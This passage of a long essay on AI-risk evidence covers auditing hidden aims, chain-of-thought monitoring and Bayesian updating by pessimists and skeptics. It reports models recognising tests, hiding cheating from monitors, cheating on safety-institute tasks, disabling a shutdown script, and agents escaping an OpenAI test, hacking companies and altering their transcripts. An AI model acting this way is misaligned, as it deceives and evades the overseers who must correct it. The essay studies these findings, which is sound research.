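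The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the models. It used another AI to write many different openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools for reading internals helped somewhat with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations. One tool that adjusted a model's activations to make it more honest lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3%.

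Training the models more thoroughly not to confess made them harder to audit. This is a mild version of what Yudkowsky warned would happen if developers trained an AI against a detector. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models this way on purpose, but a company could do the same by accident if it kept retraining a model until it passed its audits.

Nobody yet knows how well these results apply to aims that arise by themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers usually implant a behavior with a short, narrow round of extra training, that the results can depend heavily on how they do it, and that it's unclear whether a tool that finds implanted behaviors will find natural ones. An implanted aim might be easier to find than a natural one because the training leaves an unusual mark, or harder because the researchers taught the model to conceal it.

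### Models that recognize tests

The argument from opacity depends partly on the idea that an AI might behave well because it knows people are watching, and this now happens. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers found a pattern in its activations that corresponded to thinking it was in a test, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

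Models don't always mention that they suspect a test. In one test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, Anthropic's English descriptions showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time, although the model never wrote about it. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that these percentages aren't well calibrated and are more useful for comparing tests with one another. When they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, the measured suspicion tended to fall, as expected if the method were detecting something real.

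Pessimists are right that they predicted this problem and that Sonnet 4.5's good test results were misleading. Their critics are also right that researchers noticed the problem and partly corrected for it by looking inside the model. The correction worked because the researchers could find the pattern and the model could not hide it. A more capable model might not leave such an obvious pattern.

### Lower ambitions

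In the same essay, Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind announced that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, a goal that still felt "far out of reach." They would instead work on practical problems, using whatever method was simplest. Much of their disappointment was with sparse autoencoders, a common tool for extracting features. They had predicted that a classifier built from features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features also did no better than a much simpler technique at suppressing a model's awareness that it was being tested.

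This caused an argument on the Alignment Forum. One commenter wrote that whole parts of the field had stopped trying to do work that could solve alignment, and wanted younger researchers to know what they were giving up. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that not everyone thinks people must understand intelligence from first principles or die. Soares would side with the first commenter, since he thinks AI became more dangerous when researchers stopped looking for a theory of how minds work.

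Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on December 3 that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. In July the team published the "J-lens," which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations, according to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*. By October the team had a version that more reliably picked up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, reports that many people took the July paper as a claim that Claude is conscious, although Anthropic had only drawn an analogy with one theory of conscious thought.

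In 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. The company may not meet it. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment stress-testing, wrote in September 2026 that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Reading a model's internals will work on far more capable models only if what the internals represent can still be put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some of it can't. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behavior might be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods could detect it. Their system also writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to describe the activations at a single token, so reading an entire transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. An AI that works for days produces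 far more than that.

### Reading the model's own reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This may be the best news pessimists have had about deep learning. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out between one word and the next. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and people can read them too. Yudkowsky had something close to this in mind when he counted the central role of language models as slightly raising the odds of success.

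In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and about forty other researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety*. The group included Bengio, Shane Legg and Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagree about many other things. The paper argues that an AI planning something difficult and harmful would often have to write about it in its chain of thought, so developers should monitor that text and preserve their ability to do so.

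"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" calls the chance to read a model's written reasoning fragile because developers could lose it in several ways. Heavier training for correct answers might make the text drift away from readable English. Developers might also penalize models for writing bad thoughts, which could teach the models to leave those thoughts out. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had seen this happen earlier in 2025, when they penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Companies might also switch to designs that reason in activations without writing anything.

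A chain of thought can also leave out what drove the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

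These figures understate how useful written reasoning is for catching dangerous plans. A model can follow a hint in one step, so it doesn't need to write about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when a task was hard enough that they needed written reasoning. The hint experiment does show that people can't treat that reasoning as a complete record of a model's motives. It is more likely to reveal a plan to break into a computer network, which takes many steps, than a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which may take none.

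Reading a model's written reasoning is sometimes enough to explain its behavior. Nanda's team at DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems. The model's reasoning suggested that this apparent resistance to shutdown was just confusion, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that shutdown came first, it always complied. This is reassuring about Gemini's motives, but an instruction that someone has to spell out correctly is weak protection if the model is more powerful and the instructions are more complicated.

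### The escape at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI broke loose and hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said afterward that its system for monitoring chains of thought would have caught the agents' early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) uses this to argue for monitoring, in response to a physicist who had cited the incident as proof that monitoring doesn't work.

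Henry also describes the evidence available to investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who spent six days at OpenAI reading about 1,300 transcripts. The agents believed that somebody would score these transcripts, and had done a lot of research on how to fake, edit or delete them. METR found successful but small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out having missed better ones. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the internals of the main model involved, and the investigators couldn't ask it questions.

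So the agents' written reasoning was useful evidence, and they were already trying to tamper with it. Other incidents are more encouraging. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

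This advantage seems to be shrinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can do more unwritten reasoning, monitors will miss more of what it plans. Chains of thought would protect people from far more capable AI only if the AI still needed to write out its reasoning to do anything dangerous, and if companies avoided training it to write innocent-looking text and kept the records somewhere it couldn't reach.

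### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, but researchers can try to infer one from what it chooses. Economists do something similar with shoppers. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving money to political events and people's deaths. The researchers repeated each comparison, swapping the order of the options, and assumed that a model's utility for an outcome $x$ varies randomly around an average $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The chance that it prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

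$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu_x$ is 1, $\mu_y$ is 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time. The researchers looked for the averages and variances that best matched all of a model's answers.

If a model chose at random, or preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, no set of numerical scores for the options would fit its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that such scores fit more capable models better. Larger models gave more consistent answers and had circular preferences less often.

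Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. The researchers compared outcomes with different numbers of people to work out how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one in Japan. It would presumably still answer yes if a user asked it directly whether people's lives have equal value.

Pessimists have reason to see this as confirmation. They had long argued that more capable systems would tend to behave as if they were maximizing a utility function, and nobody at OpenAI had chosen that exchange rate. Critics can answer that consistent answers to a questionnaire don't show that a model has a goal. The models had to choose an option even if they had no opinion, and their choices had no consequences. GPT-4o doesn't try to change the world to save Japanese lives, and a person's answers to thousands of strange hypothetical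 questions might also imply an embarrassing exchange rate.

The method is more useful than reading a model's opinions about ethics, because it can reveal something the model wouldn't admit to. But it depends on the model choosing sincerely. An AI hiding its aims could answer as a friendlier one would, and the researchers would then recover the friendlier AI's utility function. Even a sincere AI might choose differently once it had options that no questionnaire had covered, just as the robot in the corridor seemed to want the coin until somebody moved the coin.

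### When models cheat

What models do may be better evidence of their aims than what they say they would choose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating in its tests if it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all of them cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and some clearly knew the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out, while Claude Mythos Preview made exceptions for itself. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI it used to search the records for cheating may have missed some.

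The institute warns that a more capable model could do more harm even if it cheated no more often than today's models, because it might find methods that are harder to detect. A model that seldom cheated in tests might also have learned to recognize tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Low cheating rates would be good evidence about a far more capable model only if it couldn't distinguish tests from real work, or behaved the same way in both.

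### Alien or human?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe models' misbehavior as a sign of alien drives, while Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize find it recognizably human. Much of the newer evidence fits the second description. Students also try to find out who will see their work, and plenty of people have knowingly broken a rule despite feeling bad about it. The human writing an AI learned from would include examples of both.

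Some strange behavior looks less strange once researchers find its cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. It answered one question about vodka in Russian, and still did so when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". English descriptions of its activations suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. No human assistant would make this mistake, but the model made it because of its training data, not because it had an alien drive to speak Russian.

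Pessimists can fairly reply that Anthropic hadn't meant to teach the model this behavior and that nobody predicted it. Finding the cause of a mistake afterward puts a company in a good position to fix it, but only if people survive the mistake.

A model can also sound human while working very differently. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and the model combines the two to get 95. When asked how it did this, the model describes carrying the 1, as children learn to do in school. It had learned to add and to explain addition from different kinds of experience. Its explanation of why it cheated, or why it didn't, might be just as unreliable.

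This weakens the argument that familiar-sounding behavior must come from familiar motives. But an unfamiliar mechanism doesn't imply a bad aim. The clock network added numbers using trigonometry, which no person would do, and still got the right sums.

In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was shown a note saying it would get a reward for an even number. A user then asked it for a random odd number, and it answered 42. Some people could call this alien because the model did what would score well instead of what the user wanted, while others could compare it to a salesman working on commission. The result depended on small details, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model, so it is weak evidence of what Claude generally wants.

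Whether such a motive is human probably matters less for predicting catastrophe than whether it would persist in an AI that could take whatever it wanted. Ambition is a human motive, and it has been dangerous in people with armies. But if AIs acquire something like ordinary human decency from human writing, that would be much more reassuring than a low cheating rate, because decent people usually stay fairly decent in unfamiliar situations. No experiment so far can distinguish decency from a good imitation of it in an AI that has never had the chance to take over.

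## Whether the updates obey the rules of probability

People who say that deep learning made catastrophe more likely are implying that its success was more probable if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Let $D$ stand for catastrophe and $O$ for the discovery that powerful AI would come from opaque networks instead of something more readable. By Bayes' rule, someone who makes this discovery should multiply her odds of catastrophe by the ratio of those two probabilities, $P(O\mid D)/P(O\mid \neg D)$, called the likelihood ratio. If she starts with an 80% chance of catastrophe, her odds are 4 to 1. If she thinks the likelihood ratio is about 1.5, her odds should rise to about 6 to 1, or 86%. If she thinks opaque AI was equally likely to succeed either way, she should stay at 80%, even if she dislikes opaque AI.

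The same numbers also determine what she should have thought if a readable technology had won. Yudkowsky himself wrote about this in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), which begins with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, because witches try to look virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt.

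Yudkowsky's objection is that these arguments break a rule of probability. Before someone makes an observation, her present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold afterward, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each:

$$P(D) = P(D\mid O)\,P(O) + P(D\mid \neg O)\,P(\neg O).$$

So if one result would make her more worried, the other must make her less worried. Spee could catch the accusers breaking this rule because he had met women of both kinds. It's harder to catch a pessimist breaking it, because AI has only one history, so nobody has seen how pessimists would have reacted if a readable technology had succeeded.

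### Rising from 80% and from 95%

Suppose the person at 80% had given opaque AI a 70% chance of winning out. If its success moves her to 86%, her estimate $x$ for the other case has to satisfy

$$0.80 = 0.70 \times 0.86 + 0.30 \times x,$$

which makes $x$ 66%. She was committed to falling to 66% if a readable technology had won. If she would really have stayed at 80% in that case, she isn't entitled to 86% now.

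How much her probability of catastrophe could rise depends on how surprised she was. Had she given opaque AI a 95% chance, it could have risen to at most $0.80/0.95$, or 84%, which is short of 86%, even if readable AI would have made her certain of survival. The success of deep learning can make a pessimist much more pessimistic only if she had thought it might well fail, as Yudkowsky did.

Someone who starts at 95% has much less room to rise. If he also gave opaque AI a 70% chance, and its success moves him to 98%, he was committed to falling to 88% if it had not succeeded. His rise of three percentage points takes stronger evidence than her rise from 80% to 86%. His odds go from 19:1 to 49:1, a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. The evidence that moved her would have taken him only to just under 97%.

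This is why "it changed little" and "it made things much worse" can both be true. A critic who compares a pessimist's old 95% estimate of catastrophe with his new estimate of 98% sees little change. The pessimist may be thinking about the chance of survival, which has dropped from 5% to 2%.

A low starting probability of catastrophe leaves room for a much larger rise, but that rise requires very strong evidence. In an online argument about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, one critic imagined a person who reaches 5% using only the abstract reasoning available in the 19th century, then goes to 95% after seeing deep learning. The critic argued that deep learning would then be the main source of that person's worry. Such an update moves the odds from 1:19 to 19:1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 361. It's hard to see how the opacity of deep learning alone could be 361 times as probable in a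 doomed world as in a safe one.

In December 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI seemed to deny that anything had changed. A commenter on his post *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021) had said that MIRI bet heavily against deep learning and lost. Bensinger agreed that Yudkowsky hadn't expected neural networks to be a big deal, and that MIRI had bet on finding an approach that was easier to align. But he wrote that MIRI was "just as pessimistic" as ever about people's ability to align deep networks.

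This is compatible with a large update. The person who went from 80% to 86% already thought catastrophe was 86% likely if AI turned out to be opaque. Her estimate of the risk from opaque AI hasn't changed, but she is more worried because she has learned that this is the kind people built.

But Bensinger also said that MIRI had thought its search for a better approach would probably fail. Losing a small hope can still raise someone's estimate of catastrophe a lot if success would have made her much safer. If the person at 80% had given readable AI only a 10% chance, losing that chance could still raise her estimate to 86%, but only if success would have cut it to 26%. MIRI's researchers may have believed something like that, but they didn't publish the numbers that would show it.

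### Is good behavior a bad sign?

Pessimists can be alarmed when an AI misbehaves and unimpressed when it doesn't without breaking the rules of probability, though critics compare this to the reasoning in witch trials. Suppose a model with bad aims would misbehave in a certain test 20% of the time, since it usually manages to hide them, and a model with good aims would misbehave 2% of the time. Someone who thinks a model is 80% likely to have bad aims should go up to about 98% if it misbehaves and down to about 77% if it behaves well. The rise is much larger than the fall but also much less likely, so the change she should expect before the test is zero on average.

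A pessimist who treats an AI's bad behavior as a warning must take some comfort from good behavior. A scheming AI might conceivably behave *better* in tests than an honest one. If so, a clean result would be slightly worrying, but a failed test would have to be reassuring. Anyone who believed this about Sydney could not consistently have used its outbursts as a warning.

Weak evidence of safety adds up. Ten clean tests would lower a pessimist's estimate from 80% to about 34% if the tests were independent. They aren't independent when the model recognizes that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. That is a reason to give those particular tests less weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring clean results in general.

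In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, who has worked on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, recalls overhearing a 2018 conversation about AIs that develop aims of their own during training. One speaker was willing to let experiments make him more worried, but would be reassured only by "a priori arguments," meaning ones that don't rest on observation. Carlsmith allows that the remark was offhand, but says that evidence doesn't work that way. If experiments can raise someone's estimate of the risk, other results from the same experiments would have to lower it.

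### When people can see their own alarm coming

Carlsmith explains that the rule lets people predict which way they will probably change their minds, though many think it doesn't. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper with the result, can be 99% sure that she is about to become more confident. Her confidence will probably rise by one point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so her expected change is zero.

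He borrows a less obvious case from Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts. A woman in a boat thinks there's an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after one mile will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her chance of dying is therefore 8%, but she's 80% sure that after a mile she'll see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%. So she can expect to grow more afraid of dying, even though she'll probably survive.

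Some pessimists are in a similar position. One might give people a 60% chance of ever building superintelligence and think it would be 95% likely to end in catastrophe, which puts his initial estimate of catastrophe at 57%. That estimate climbs toward 95% with every year in which progress doesn't stall, but a long stall would bring it down toward zero. A critic who sees only the increases might wrongly conclude that he takes everything as bad news. Continued progress alone can never take him past 95%, so he would need other evidence to reach 99%.

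Carlsmith also gives an easy check. People should give at most a 1 in $x$ chance to their estimate ever being $x$ times as high as it is now. Someone at 1%, for instance, should give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%, because 10% of 10% already accounts for the whole 1%.

He applied this to himself. His 2021 report put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%, which implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did build it. When he imagined actually facing such machines, he expected to be a lot more scared than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought such a large increase less than 50% likely. He considered whether he had received enough bad news in the meantime to justify the change, and decided that he had probably just been wrong the first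 time.

The limit is equally strict for people who are nearly certain of doom, if they apply it to the chance of survival. Someone who puts doom at 95% can assign at most a 10% chance to ever coming down to 50%. At 99.5%, the figure Roose heard from Yudkowsky, the maximum is 1%. A person who says 99.5% and also thinks that research on reading networks has a one in twenty chance of bringing her down to 50% has contradicted herself, and at least one of her two figures is too high.

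Yudkowsky once made a remark that seems to conflict with his own rule. He wrote that, after learning about a subject, he had sometimes realized he should have been able to predict that almost any specific fact would move him in the same direction. He was writing about forecasts of when AI will arrive, not about the chance of doom. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) works through the algebra and finds no conflict. If nearly everything a person might learn would raise their estimate, the estimate is too low and they should raise it now. A commenter compared this to planning a project. People can't say what will go wrong, but they know that almost any setback would delay the project, so they should allow for a delay before they know its cause.

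This lets a pessimist legitimately become more worried without new evidence, by noticing that she had been too hopeful. But she can do this only once, because good and bad news should balance again after the correction. Someone who has lowered her hopes five times in a row should wonder whether she is noticing only the bad news.

Carlsmith warns against applying the rule too strictly. People don't have probabilities for everything they might later think, and someone who finds that her old estimate was foolish should replace it, even if the jump makes her past self look irrational. This advice is sensible, but it makes the rule harder to enforce, because anyone who breaks it can say the earlier estimate was a mistake.

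### Four tests

A principled update should pass four tests, all of which follow from the rules above:

- Someone who knew the pessimist's views could have said in advance which way this observation would move her.
- The opposite observation would have reassured her.
- The size of the change fits the strength of the evidence.
- She also lowers her estimate when the news is good.

Growing more alarmed because neural networks are opaque is at least an update in the right direction, since Yudkowsky and MIRI had written that they disliked opaque AI before neural networks succeeded. MIRI preferred logic-based systems in 2013, which suggests that the success of one would have reassured it somewhat. But in 2008 Yudkowsky said that traditional symbolic AI was hopeless and that the default outcome was an unfriendly AI, so it isn't clear how much that success would have reassured him.

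The size of the change is the hardest thing to judge. A comment under Barnett's essay that appears to be Yudkowsky's calls the success of deep learning a "huge" update. That should mean that a more readable technology would have been hugely reassuring, and even more so if it had seemed the less likely outcome. Nobody at MIRI seems to have written down a probability for readable AI and an estimate of the risk with and without it. Those three numbers would be enough to calculate what the overall risk estimate should have been before deep learning succeeded.

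### Good news that pessimists have counted

Pessimists have acknowledged several pieces of good news:

- The comment that appears to be Yudkowsky's counts the possible central role of language models as a small update in favor of success. Another LessWrong commenter remembered him calling deep learning a small positive update because of chains of thought and a large negative one because of inscrutability, but couldn't find where he had said it.
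- MIRI's staff took some comfort in the public's new willingness to discuss extinction. Carlsmith had noticed in 2023 that the world's sympathy surprised some doomers in the direction of optimism.
- Duncan Sabien accepted that training's preference for simple rules is a reason for slightly more hope.

These concessions are all small, but they show that the pessimists haven't ignored good news altogether. We can't tell from the list whether the concessions are small because the news was minor or because the pessimists gave it too little weight, as Barnett argues they did with GPT-4's grasp of human values.

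Bensinger's 2021 post appears to be a much longer list. He wrote most of it for friends in 2018, to correct people who seemed too gloomy to him, and he warned readers that it was one-sided. Among other things, he pointed out that people have a good record with technical problems, and that one working solution would make up for ten thousand failures. He thought a single project could solve alignment without waiting for the rest of the world to behave sensibly, and that safe AI could then help with any remaining problems.

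Nearly all of these would have been true whichever technology had succeeded, so they are reasons to start from a lower estimate and don't show how Bensinger responds to news.

Bensinger also gave a different kind of reason in 2018, which was that MIRI's researchers thought the problem was doable and would probably drop their line of research if success began to seem too unlikely. If he took their persistence as a reason for hope, he had to become more worried if they gave up. Soares reported in 2020 that the project had largely failed. By the end of 2021, Bensinger wrote that he was a bit more pessimistic than he had been in 2018 and would remove the line saying that Soares and Yudkowsky felt good about MIRI's research. A reader of the 2018 list could have predicted that such a failure would make him more pessimistic.

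A person who counts both good and bad news can also end up roughly where she started. In the argument about 19th-century reasoning, a participant who knew machine learning well, and who puts the chance of doom below 50%, said that language models had been somewhat reassuring and that the later move toward training AI on long tasks had been somewhat worrying, though less so because it was bound to come eventually. Another participant thought that the technical details of today's AI are about as useful for predicting superintelligence as the nerve cells of beetles are for predicting a government. Someone who believes that shouldn't take much comfort from today's polite chatbots or be much alarmed by their opacity.

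### What would move each side

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people, in the spring of 2023, to say beforehand what would change their minds about AI risk. Eleven participants were worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the field. The other eleven were skeptical, and nine of them were "superforecasters," people with outstanding records at predicting world events. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100, while the median skeptic gave 0.1%.

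For eight weeks they read, argued online and met in pairs to explain each other's views. They also proposed events that might happen by 2030 and estimated how each would affect their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues asked only what participants would think if the event happened. They worked out the other answer themselves, as the rule allows. A worried participant with the alias Riley, for example, started at 30%. Riley gave a 20% chance that at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would halve their own estimates by 2030, and would fall to 15% if they did. If they don't, Riley's estimate has to be

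$$\frac{0.30 - 0.20 \times 0.15}{0.80} \approx 34\%.$$

The table gives median estimates of the risk for some of the events. Each figure is a separate median, so a group's two answers needn't average to its original estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Worried, if it happens | Worried, if not | Skeptics, if it happens | Skeptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
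| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 32.4% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 2% | 23.8% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Researchers show, partly by theory, that a capable language model will never describe violence | 8% | 23.8% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 18.9% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
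| Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk reaches 5% | 28% | 16.7% | 1.0% | 0.02% |

The violence question matters most for the dispute about opacity. Several worried participants explained that they didn't much care about violence but did care about the theoretical demonstration, because anyone who could give one would have to understand language models far better than people do now. They thought this only 10% likely, but it would have cut the median estimate to 8%. So networks that people could understand would reassure at least some worried researchers, which makes it reasonable for them to be more worried without them.

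Worried participants disagreed about which way some events should move them. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, one participant would have added ten percentage points because this would show that dangerous AI was close. Another would have become a bit less worried because finding this out would have required very good testing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for a ten-minute forecast about AI disasters that kill growing numbers of people, the median among worried participants rose to 37%. On a similar question that they considered for about an hour, the median fell to 17%. If the participants hadn't written their answers down beforehand, a critic could have accused them of finding bad news in either result, and they would have had trouble proving otherwise.

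The question about copying and evading shutdown was still the best one for bringing the two sides together. In a typical pair, Yael, who was worried, started at 22.9%, and Blake, a skeptic, started at 0.2%. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, Yael rises to 30.5% and Blake hardly moves, so they disagree more. If evaluators don't, Yael drops to 19.4%. On average, they can expect the gap between them to shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Six other events, including faster American economic growth and a law requiring companies to test AI before release, had no effect on the median person in either group.

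Each group's most informative question for the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would not have changed their views at all if the alignment researchers became calmer. Relying on peers in this way may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that something important has happened. But it also means that a group can keep the same view for a long time while its members wait for one another to change.

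Much of the disagreement was about timing. When the researchers asked about a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, the median estimate was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the skeptics. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics expected this by 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinctions of animals that followed the arrival of humans.

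The participants also had real news to respond to, because GPT-4 had just come out. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates during the project and none raised them, so the median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%. These people didn't treat all news as confirming doom, even in a spring when AI was advancing quickly. But they were chosen partly for being good at discussing the subject with opponents, and none of them started above 65%, so their example is weak evidence about people at 95%.

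In the institute's previous tournament, in 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve. Underestimating progress this much needn't have changed their view of the risk. The median skeptic in the 2023 study gave the same estimate of the risk, 0.12%, whether or not AI became good at coding.

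Skeptics said they would respond to demonstrations of danger. The agents that escaped inside OpenAI in 2026 are evidence about part of the question on copying and evading shutdown, but a yes requires three abilities and a finding by evaluators. The median skeptic gave a yes by 2030 a 1% chance. If it happened, that skeptic would make a very large update, raising their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.
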